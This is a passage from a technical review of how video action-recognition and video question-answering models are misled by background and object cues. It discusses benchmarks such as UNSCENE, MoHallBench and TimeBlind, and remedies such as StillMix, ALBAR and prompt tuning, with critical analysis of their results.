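Shvetsova and colleagues used the object classifier to make harder versions of the benchmarks. They trained nine variants with different prompt wordings and samples of training clips, and dropped a test clip only if all nine got it right. This removed 73% of UCF101, 55% of Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-600, 48% of Kinetics-700, 24% of Moments in Time and 7% of Something-Something V2.

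The researchers then ran 30 published video models, 24 of them on action classification. On Kinetics-400, one of the strongest fell from 85.6% on the full set to 72.4% on the reduced set, and one of the weakest fell from 61.4% to 36.9%. Losses ranged from 0.9 to 23.7 points on UCF101 and were about 2 to 3 points on Something-Something V2. They conclude that current models rely strongly on objects, and that larger models and those with more training data tend to rely on them less.

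The first conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the drop alone. Removing the clips that are easy for one classifier will lower the score of almost any other, because blurred or oddly filmed clips are hard for all of them. A larger share of the remaining clips will also be mislabeled, as is true of the clips that any good classifier gets wrong.

A good control would use a classifier that has no access to objects, such as one based only on the positions of people's joints, to remove the same number of clips. If models rely on objects, their accuracy would drop more on the version filtered with the object-based classifier than on this control.

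Part of the drop also comes from a change in the mix of classes. Classes tied to an object lose most of their clips, so harder classes make up a larger share of the remaining set. Shvetsova and colleagues therefore made a second version that removes the same number of clips but keeps the original class proportions. On this version, the weak model lost 16.2 points instead of 24.5, and the strong one lost 9.4 instead of 13.2.

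Whether the strong or the weak model was affected more by losing the easy clips depends on the measure. The strong model lost fewer points, but its error rate nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 27.6%, while the weak model's rose by a factor of only 1.6. The measure also matters in the video retrieval tests, where larger models lost more points than smaller ones. One retrieval model lost 12.4 points from a score of 38.7% and another lost 8.9 from 26.5%, but both lost about a third of their score.

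The reduced set is also less useful for finding misleading cues because it mixes clips whose objects give no clue to the action with clips whose objects suggest the wrong one. Only the second kind resembles the tree case. The object classifier could separate them. If all nine variants label a swinging clip "climbing tree" because the object list is "person, rope, tree", that clip is a good test of whether a video model can recognize swinging despite the tree.

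### Actions in unusual places and places without action

Video question-answering models can be tested more directly, by asking about an action that fits the scene but isn't happening. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) built the UNSCENE benchmark for this in *MASH-VLM*. They collected 719 YouTube videos of people doing something in an unusual place, such as boxing in a library, and 601 videos of places with nobody in them, such as a snowy mountain.

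The language model GPT-4-turbo generated the tempting wrong answers. It listed likely actions when given only the name of the place, and likely places when given the name of the action. For someone kicking a ball on a basketball court, it listed "dunking" as an action and "soccer field" as a place. Each test item pairs a question whose correct answer is yes with one about a wrong suggestion, whose correct answer is no. A model scores only if it gets both right, so random answers would score 25% and always answering yes would score zero.

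| Model | Action, empty scene | Action, unusual place | Place, unusual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| VideoChat | 33.6% | 22.1% | 24.2% |
| Chat-UniVi | 6.7% | 22.5% | 23.4% |
| VideoChat2 | 30.8% | 42.0% | 51.0% |
| ST-LLM | 24.8% | 44.4% | 36.3% |
| MASH-VLM | 54.9% | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Several scores are below 25%, which suggests that the models answer yes to almost anything. Bae and colleagues' own model, MASH-VLM, is designed to process appearance and movement separately, and it has by far the best average. But its lead comes from the empty scenes and from naming the place. It does worse than two of the older models on actions in unusual places, the part closest to swinging among trees.

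The unusual places explain only part of the low scores. A model that can't recognise kicking on a football pitch won't recognise it on a basketball court either, so the scores need to be compared with those for the same actions in their ordinary settings. GPT-4-turbo also suggested actions without seeing the videos, so the videos may show some of the actions it suggested. For the basketball court, it suggested "throwing a ball", among other things, which a person kicking a ball around might well do at some point.

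### Wrong answers that fit the scene

*MoHallBench* chooses its wrong answers by counting instead of asking a language model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, tested whether models report movements that are absent from a video, using 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions. For the part about scenes, they counted how often each action occurs in 15 kinds of place in Charades, a dataset of everyday activities in homes. From the count *N*(*s*, *a*) of action *a* in scene *s* they calculated the share of the scene's actions that are *a*, and compared it with the share of *a* overall. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

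$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')} \qquad \mathrm{PMI}(s,a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

A positive PMI means the action is more common in this scene than elsewhere. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 action labels, 200 of them from clips at a pool.

| Action | Labels at the pool | Labels overall | P(a given pool) | P(a) | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving | 60 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.008 | 3.62 |
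| Standing | 50 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Reading | 2 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −1.10 |

Diving and standing are about equally likely at this pool, but only diving is specific to the place, because people stand everywhere. The benchmark uses an action as a wrong answer if it is likely in the scene, has a positive pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the scene, and does not occur in the clip. For a clip of someone reading by the pool, "diving" would be an ideal wrong answer.

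Each question comes in two wordings, similar to "Does the video show diving?" and "Does the video show no one diving?". Averaging over both prevents a model from gaining by always saying yes. The strict score requires correct answers to both wordings. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks from the true action, a tempting wrong one, a random one and "None of these".

Chen and colleagues tested ten open-source models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 32 frames per clip. The table shows the results for scenes.

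| Model | Accuracy, action present | Accuracy, tempting action absent | Strict score | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-LM | 86.1% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 88.6% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 76.1% |
| InternVL3 | 91.7% | 55.5% | 50.1% | 74.5% |
| Molmo-2 | 91.2% | 57.0% | 49.9% | 78.2% |
| Tarsier2 | 90.9% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 82.4% |
| VideoLlama3 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 47.1% | 53.8% |
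| LLaVA-Video | 89.1% | 46.5% | 37.9% | 77.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 77.9% | 49.8% | 34.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90.6% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.3% | 43.1% | 26.3% | 72.8% |

Most models confirm a real action about 90% of the time but are little better than chance at rejecting one that merely fits the place. InternVL3, whose larger version named the person's action almost as often as the background's in action-swap videos, shows the same imbalance. Models had more trouble with objects than with scenes. When the wrong answer was something people often do with an object in the clip, the best strict score was only 36.8%. The object and scene results aren't directly comparable, however, because the questions differ.

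Qwen3-VL's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. When asked the plain question, the model rejected 89.4% of the absent actions that were least likely in the scene, but only 47.6% of the most likely ones. With the negated question, it was right for 43.0% and 49.6% respectively. The model seems to handle the negated question poorly whatever the scene, so averaging the two forms hides how strongly its plain answers depend on the scene.

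Chen and colleagues then took only actions that were likely in the scene and sorted them by PMI. Accuracy was 66.6% for actions with a high PMI and 41.7% for those with a low PMI, so common actions misled the model more easily than actions specific to the place. In the invented example, it would be more likely to wrongly report someone standing than someone diving. Their explanation is that an action like diving requires clear visual evidence, while picking something up fits nearly any scene.

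Missing labels could also explain some of this. People pick things up and put them down so often that annotators may not have recorded every instance, in which case the model would be right that the action occurs. Watching the clips in which Qwen3-VL accepted a common action would show how often this happened. If the labels are accurate, the result complicates the usual account of the pool case, because a strong link between a place and an action would not be the main source of false reports.

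For another test in the benchmark, Chen and colleagues cut videos of real dives short before the diver reached the water and asked Qwen3-VL whether the clips showed the entry. The model's accuracy was 80.4% when a clip contained only the first 10% of the dive, but fell to 13.5% at 40% and 0.5% at 70%. The model evidently reports an entry once the dive is under way, not whenever a board and a pool are visible, since both are usually in view from the start. An entry is a reasonable prediction at that point, but the video doesn't show one.

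### Videos that differ only in what happens

A benchmark can also stop context from helping by pairing videos that share it. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of short videos, and both videos in a pair show the same people, objects and background. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each question differs between the two videos. The main score counts a pair only if a model answers both questions correctly for both videos, which random guessing would achieve 6.3% of the time.

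People scored 98.2%. Of more than 20 models, Gemini 3 Pro did best with 48.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 46.3%. The best open-source model, Molmo2-8B, scored 31.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 13.6%. Some of the shortfall arose because the models received one frame per second. At five frames per second Gemini 3 Pro rose to 56.2%, but at ten it dropped to 49.7%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the newest models.

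The benchmark covers more than action recognition, and the models had particular trouble with the speed, force and size of movements. On pairs that differ in the action itself, such as opening or closing a door, GPT-5 scored 62.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 50.0%.

To check that nobody can solve *TimeBlind* without following the events, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 three reduced versions of the input.

| What GPT-5 received | Single answers correct | Pairs fully correct |
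|---|---|---|
| Question and frames in order | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Question and one random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Question and frames in random order | 49.6% | 3.0% |

All three reductions bring accuracy on single answers down to about 50%, the level of guessing. The design guarantees this for the question-only version, because a model without the video cannot tell the two halves of a pair apart, and any answer it gives will be right for one and wrong for the other. That result confirms that the pairs are well balanced but reveals nothing new about GPT-5. The single frame is a more informative check, because it could have revealed a visible difference between the videos that the annotators had missed.

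The shuffled frames are the strictest of the three because they remove only the order. It is slightly surprising that GPT-5 scored no better than chance on them, since even out of order, the frames should show a shaken cup in different positions and a still cup in the same one. GPT-5 may have treated the shuffled frames as a confusing video.

*TimeBlind* never sets the context against the action, so a low score shows that a model has trouble following movement, not that trees or pools mislead it. Its three controls would reveal more if applied to a suspected cue. Someone could show a model a clip of a person swinging, with trees in view, and ask whether the person is swinging or climbing, then repeat the question without the video. If the model tends to answer "climbing" even without the video, that tendency comes from the wording. If the tendency appears only with a single frame, it comes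 from the image. If it persists with all the frames and doesn't change when they are shuffled, the model isn't using the order of the person's movements.

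## Reducing the errors and what it costs

To reduce errors from a misleading cue, someone using a finished model can change only its input, such as the class names, the prompts or the number of frames. A team that trains its own classifier can also change the training method or collect different clips. Any of these changes can lower accuracy on other clips.

### New prompts for clips that show a cue

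Varma and colleagues repair a contrastive model without changing its weights. For each cluster that TRoVe flags, they run CoOp, a method that learns prompts, on the labelled development clips with at least one frame in the cluster. CoOp replaces the fixed words of a template such as "a video of a person [label]" with vectors, and adjusts these so that the model classifies the clips as accurately as possible. If any frame of a new clip falls into the cluster, the repaired system uses the learned prompts. Otherwise, it uses the usual ones.

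The table shows results for each model's 20 top-ranked cues on the half of the Kinetics-400 validation set reserved for this test. "Affected" clips belong to the class that TRoVe paired with the cluster. "All" includes every clip with a frame in one of the 20 clusters.

| Model | Clips | Number | Top-5 before | Top-5 after | Top-1 before | Top-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | Affected | 89 | 51.7% | 94.4% | 18.0% | 61.8% |
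| VideoCLIP-XL | All | 669 | 82.2% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| ViCLIP-B | Affected | 95 | 45.3% | 95.8% | 24.2% | 62.1% |
| ViCLIP-B | All | 831 | 73.4% | 77.7% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| ViCLIP-L | Affected | 98 | 71.4% | 96.9% | 23.5% | 63.3% |
| ViCLIP-L | All | 866 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 45.6% | 50.1% |

ViCLIP-B's top-5 predictions included the correct label for 91 of the 95 affected clips, up from 43. But a trivial rule could do even better on this measure. If the system put "swinging on something" in fifth place whenever a frame fell into the tree cluster, it would get every affected swinging clip right and lose only the clips whose true label had been fifth. Learned prompts may work partly this way, because the development clips reveal which classes occur in each cluster.

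The rule would slightly lower top-5 accuracy on clips outside the affected classes, and the published figures imply that this happened for two of the three models. ViCLIP-B fell from 567 to 555 correct clips out of 736, and VideoCLIP-XL fell from 504 to 496 out of 580, while ViCLIP-L rose from 598 to 604 out of 768.

Top-1 accuracy is a stricter test because it counts only the top-ranked class. ViCLIP-B gave 36 more correct answers on affected clips and 29 more on the others. ViCLIP-L gained 39 on affected clips with no net loss on the others. VideoCLIP-XL also gained 39 on affected clips but lost 25 on the others, so losses in other classes offset most of its improvement.

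The gains don't show that the static cues caused the errors. Varma and colleagues compare the learned prompts with the default ones, but tuning on labelled clips from a benchmark tends to raise accuracy on that benchmark anyway. A better comparison would be with prompts tuned on random groups containing the same number of clips. If those prompts raised accuracy as much, finding the cue would have contributed nothing to the gains.

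The results on Something-Something V2 make this comparison more important. The repair raised VideoCLIP-XL's top-5 accuracy there from 7.3% to 97.6% on affected classes, and from 30.0% to 50.5% on all clips in the flagged clusters. But Varma and colleagues attribute the model's low accuracy on this benchmark to general limits in its reasoning rather than to static cues. If they are right, the repair works just as well where static cues are not the main problem.

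The repair has other limits, even for someone who only wants fewer errors and may not care about the cause. The system still depends on the trees, because their presence now determines which prompts it uses. The learned prompts also reflect the mix of classes in the development clips, and a park's cameras would record a different mix. Predictions also take longer, because the system has to run each frame through the video network as a frozen clip to find out whether it belongs to a cluster. A clip of eight frames therefore needs nine passes instead of one.

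### Telling a model to watch the person

A video question-answering model accepts instructions, so a user can tell it to ignore the background. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini on action-swap videos. An instruction to consider only the person lowered the share of background-matching answers by 4.75 percentage points compared with the plain question "What is the action being performed?", while the opposite instruction raised it.

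The researchers then automated the search for a better prompt. GPT-4.1 proposed a prompt, the researchers tested it on a quarter of the videos, and GPT-4.1 used the scores to write the next one, for 20 rounds. On the remaining videos, these prompts lowered background errors by up to 9.85 points. That maximum is somewhat inflated if the best of the 20 prompts was chosen on the same videos used to measure it.

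In every action-swap video, the action that fits the background is wrong. A prompt that steers the model away from the action the scene suggests will therefore score well on these videos, but on ordinary clips it could make the model reject "ice skating" because there is ice. Anyone adopting such a prompt should first compare its accuracy on unedited clips with that of the plain question.

Contrastive models such as VideoCLIP-XL can't follow such instructions, because their video networks receive no text.

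### Hiding the place from the network

Developers who can train the network have stronger options. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, attached a second classifier that tries to name the kind of place from the same features that the network uses to name the action. Training improves this scene classifier, but also changes the features to make its task harder. The feature network minimises

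$$L = L_{\text{action}} - \lambda L_{\text{scene}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the errors of the two classifiers and λ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the network works against the scene classifier. The Kinetics clips have no scene labels, so the researchers used the predictions of a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. They also covered the people in copies of the clips and trained the network to give all actions equal probability on these copies.

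On a part of Kinetics with 200 classes, the accuracy of the scene classifier fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, where guessing gives 0.3%. The researchers then trained the network further on other benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB51, from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF101 and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. The relative gain was larger where the setting reveals less about the action, as one would expect if the network had learned to rely less on places. (The correlation of −0.90 comes from seven data points, but these are splits of only three benchmarks.)

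The method did less well in a later test by Li and colleagues, who built the tests with replaced backgrounds and pasted still figures. They applied it to a small Video Swin Transformer on Kinetics-400. Accuracy on ordinary clips fell by 1.7 points, while accuracy on people in front of new backgrounds rose by only 0.6 points. A possible explanation is that the features still contained scene information in a form that the scene classifier used in training could not detect. Training a new scene classifier on the finished features would test this.

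The method also addresses only misleading cues from places. Choi and colleagues leave objects and kinds of people to future work, so the method wasn't designed for errors like the one with the toddler and the cart.

### Training a network to ignore still pictures

StillMix, which Li and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their tests, needs no list of cues. It first trains an image network to name the action from single frames. The frames on which this network is most confident go into a bank, whether the confidence comes from a place, an object or a uniform. During the training of the video network, StillMix blends a frame *z* from the bank into a clip *x*:

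$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda)\, z_{\text{frozen}}$$

Here *z*<sub>frozen</sub> is the frame repeated to the length of the clip, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blended clip keeps the label of *x*. For example, a clip of someone bowling might have a faint still of a tree over it, and the network still has to predict "bowling".

The table compares StillMix with other methods on the small transformer. ActorCutMix, like FAME, pastes foregrounds onto other backgrounds for training. Higher is better in every column except "frozen figures", where a high score means the network can name the action from a motionless person.

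| Training method | Ordinary clips | New backgrounds | Frozen figures | Still figure added | Rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 60.2% |
| Choi and colleagues | 72.2% | 42.3% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 60.3% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 29.0% | 61.2% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 29.5% | 60.4% |
| StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 30.8% | 62.5% |

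FAME helps most with new backgrounds, but both pasting methods also raise accuracy on frozen figures. Li and colleagues conclude that these networks compensate partly by relying more on how the person looks.

StillMix's low score on frozen figures is less impressive than it seems, because the method trains a network to disregard whatever doesn't move, and the figures in the test don't move. In a real clip, a swimsuit moves with the swimmer, so a network could pass the test and still use the swimsuit to recognize swimming. The rare scenes are a fairer test because they are unedited. StillMix gained 2.3 points on them, or about 24 of 1,038 clips, in a single training run.

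Training the image network adds about 8% to the method's training time, and accuracy on ordinary clips hardly changes. The image network may be unnecessary, because in tests on UCF101 and HMDB51, a bank of randomly chosen frames gave a contrasted accuracy only 0.1 to 2.5 points lower than a bank of selected ones.

ALBAR, the method of Fioresi and colleagues, uses frozen clips more directly. It trains the network to get the moving clip *x* right and its frozen copy *x̄* wrong. With these two goals alone, the network kept its static associations and learned to give a confident wrong answer whenever nothing moved. ALBAR therefore adds two more terms:

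$$L = \mathrm{CE}(x) - w_1\,\mathrm{CE}(\bar{x}) - w_2\,H(\bar{x}) + w_3\,\lVert \nabla_{\bar{x}} F(\bar{x}) \rVert$$

CE is the usual classification error, and *H* is the entropy of the network's prediction, which is highest when all classes get the same probability. The last term measures how much the output *F* changes when the frozen clip changes slightly, and penalising it makes training more stable. The constants *w*₁ to *w*₃ set the weight of each term.

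Fioresi and colleagues ran their own comparison on Kinetics-400, with slightly different results for the standard network:

| Training method | Ordinary clips | New backgrounds | Frozen figures | Rare scenes | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.1% | 43.0% | 20.3% | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| StillMix | 67.3% | 45.8% | 10.7% | 59.2% | 36.6% |
| ALBAR | 67.6% | 44.8% | 0.1% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
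| ALBAR with StillMix | 68.1% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 60.2% | 46.1% |

ALBAR raised contrasted accuracy by 19 points. This measure requires a right answer on the moving figure and a wrong one on the frozen figure. Simply making the standard network return a random class whenever all frames are identical would raise the score nearly as much, to about 43%, without changing how the network treats real videos. ALBAR's gains of 1.8 points on new backgrounds and 2.2 on rare scenes are better measures of its effect.

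On HMDB51, ALBAR had a larger effect, raising accuracy on clips with new backgrounds from 43.9% to 53.5% and lowering it by 1.1 points on ordinary clips. The new-background test is narrower because its edited clips all come from 256 original videos.

The method needs careful tuning. Accuracy on ordinary HMDB51 clips was 73.2% with *w*₁ set to 1, but fell to 67.8% at 2 and 51.5% at 4. Fioresi and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach assumes static information should never be useful, which is a poor assumption for "eating burger" and "eating spaghetti" because they differ largely in the food.

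### Removing the background or keeping both views

Zhou and colleagues measured how much worse a classifier performs without any background. They trained SlowOnly on 50 Kinetics classes, once with the original videos and once with only the segmented person. They also built three versions that take both inputs, with a branch for each. Two of these combine the branches midway, one by adding their features and the other by stacking them. The third learns how much weight to give the person and the background.

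In a further experiment, they doubled the training set from 24,668 to 49,336 videos by pasting each person onto an unrelated photograph of a place. The lower rows of the table show the results with these extra clips. The middle columns show how often the model predicted the person's action in the action-swap videos and how often it predicted the background's.

| Input and training | Ordinary clips | Person's action | Background's action | Mimetics |
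|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Both, added | 52.2% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Both, stacked | 51.5% | 12.8% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Both, learned weights | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Original video, extra clips | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Both, added, extra clips | 39.7% | 24.3% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Both, stacked, extra clips | 43.0% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
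| Both, learned weights, extra clips | 23.9% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

Training on the person alone almost eliminates background errors, but it also cuts accuracy on ordinary clips by more than half. Some of that loss probably comes from removing objects rather than the setting. Training on clips that also keep whatever the person is holding would show how much.

The two-input versions modestly improve the results in every column. They require segmenting every clip and using a larger network, whose extra capacity alone might explain part of the gain on ordinary clips. Feeding the original video to both branches would be a simple way to test this.

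After training on the extra clips, the version with learned weights dropped from 52.0% to 23.9% accuracy on ordinary clips, almost exactly the level of the model that sees only the person. It seems to have learned to ignore the background. The stacked version kept more of its accuracy, so the effect of the extra clips depends heavily on the network's design.

### When the loss is worth taking

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the background misleads the model in use. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on ordinary clips and *b* its accuracy on clips with an unrelated background. If a share *q* of the clips has an unrelated background, the overall accuracy is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. A remedy that changes *a*₀ to *a*₁ and *b*₀ to *b*₁ breaks even at

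$$q^{*} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{(a_0 - a_1) + (b_1 - b_0)}$$

For the model that takes only the original video, the extra clips lower accuracy by 3.4 points on ordinary clips and raise it by 5.1 points on action-swap videos. Average accuracy would therefore break even if 3.4 / 8.5, or 40%, of clips were action-swap videos. Training on the person alone would improve average accuracy only if more than about 66% of clips had an unrelated background. Few applications come close to either figure, so leaving the background in is generally better if only average accuracy matters.

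That advice doesn't suit a poolside safety system, where one missed accident matters more than several errors on harmless clips. The calculation also uses action-swap videos as a stand-in for real clips in unusual places, although models are considerably more accurate on the real clips. It is better to calculate with both accuracies measured on footage from the intended use.

### Separating place and movement in a language model

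A video question-answering model feeds the video and the question to its language model as tokens, vectors that each represent a piece of the input. Bae and colleagues argue that language models confuse actions with places partly because they mix information from all these tokens. Their model, MASH-VLM, makes spatial tokens by averaging over time, and temporal tokens from summaries of each frame and the differences between neighbouring frames. It blocks direct exchange between the two kinds, but lets the words of the question draw on both.

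Language models number their tokens in order, and a word tends to draw more on tokens with nearby numbers, so spatial tokens placed just before the question may get too much influence. MASH-VLM also gives each token a second number, chosen so that spatial and temporal tokens are equally close to the question.

On UNSCENE, the benchmark of unusual and empty places, blocking the exchange raised the average score from 42.1% to 45.4%, and the second numbering raised it to 57.9%. Accuracy on MVBench, a general video benchmark, also rose over the same steps, from 55.4% to 57.6%. But the developers had to train the model on about 430,000 examples, so someone who only uses a finished model can't apply the remedy.

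These averages don't show whether either change helps with errors like mistaking swinging for climbing, since MASH-VLM does comparatively poorly on actions in unusual places. The separation is also incomplete, because a summary of a whole frame can still encode a pool or a tree.

### Collecting different clips

A training set can also weaken a cue by including it with many different actions. Li and colleagues mention an earlier method that collects clips with similar contexts but different actions, so that the action can't be identified from the context.

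The class sizes in Kinetics-400 give an idea of the work involved. Suppose trees appear in all of the roughly 970 training clips of "climbing tree" and in half of the 332 clips of "swinging on something". Then 85% of the clips with trees in these two classes would show climbing, and balancing them would take about 800 more clips of people swinging near trees. If five people checked each candidate clip, as in the original procedure, and half of the candidates were unsuitable, this would take roughly 8,000 judgments for one cue and one pair of classes.

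Giving the existing clips more weight takes less work, but each of the 166 swinging clips with trees would need about six times its normal weight, and the network might memorise them. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that adjusting weights alone is not enough.

Artificial clips cost less than filmed ones, but their maker has to decide what belongs to the action. If a mask leaves out the cart, a clip labelled "pushing cart" becomes a false training example, so the mask should include the objects that people hold, push or sit on. Including them also preserves any misleading association with those objects, so the objects need to vary too. A collection for "pushing cart" should include adults with toy carts, children with shopping carts, and children with toys who are doing something else.

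### Trees, carts and pools

If trees in the background cause the swinging error, a trained classifier should benefit from a second input that shows only the person, or from clips with new backgrounds. If the climber-like grip causes the error, the network needs more frames or a method such as StillMix that gives movement more weight. Li and colleagues list adapting StillMix to large pretrained models as future work, so it is not yet a ready fix for VideoCLIP-XL. Users of that model could try a more specific class name, such as "swinging on a rope or swing", before tuning prompts.

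Most remedies fail in the cart case because the misleading cue is the person performing the action. Pasting the child onto new backgrounds may increase the network's reliance on how the child looks. On HMDB51, for example, FAME raised the small transformer's accuracy on frozen figures from 20.5% to 26.9%.

ALBAR has a different drawback here, because it discourages the network from using the toddler's posture in a single frame, which would be enough to rule out crawling. For a trained classifier, training on more clips of small children doing ordinary things is a better remedy. In the sports experiment by Olalere and colleagues, swapping in clips of children barely reduced accuracy on adults. For a zero-shot model such as ViCLIP-B, renaming "crawling baby" to "crawling" is the easiest fix to try.

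The pool clips need corrected labels first, because any method that learns from incomplete labels will reproduce them. If someone tuned ViCLIP-L's prompts on poolside clips labelled "somersaulting", the model could learn to apply that label to springboard dives. Its score would rise while its descriptions of the clips became less informative. New backgrounds also don't suit classes that name a place, since a person pasted onto a car park is not "jumping into pool". Reducing the errors that remain after relabelling will need clips of people beside pools who are not diving, including some who turn somersaults on the tiles.
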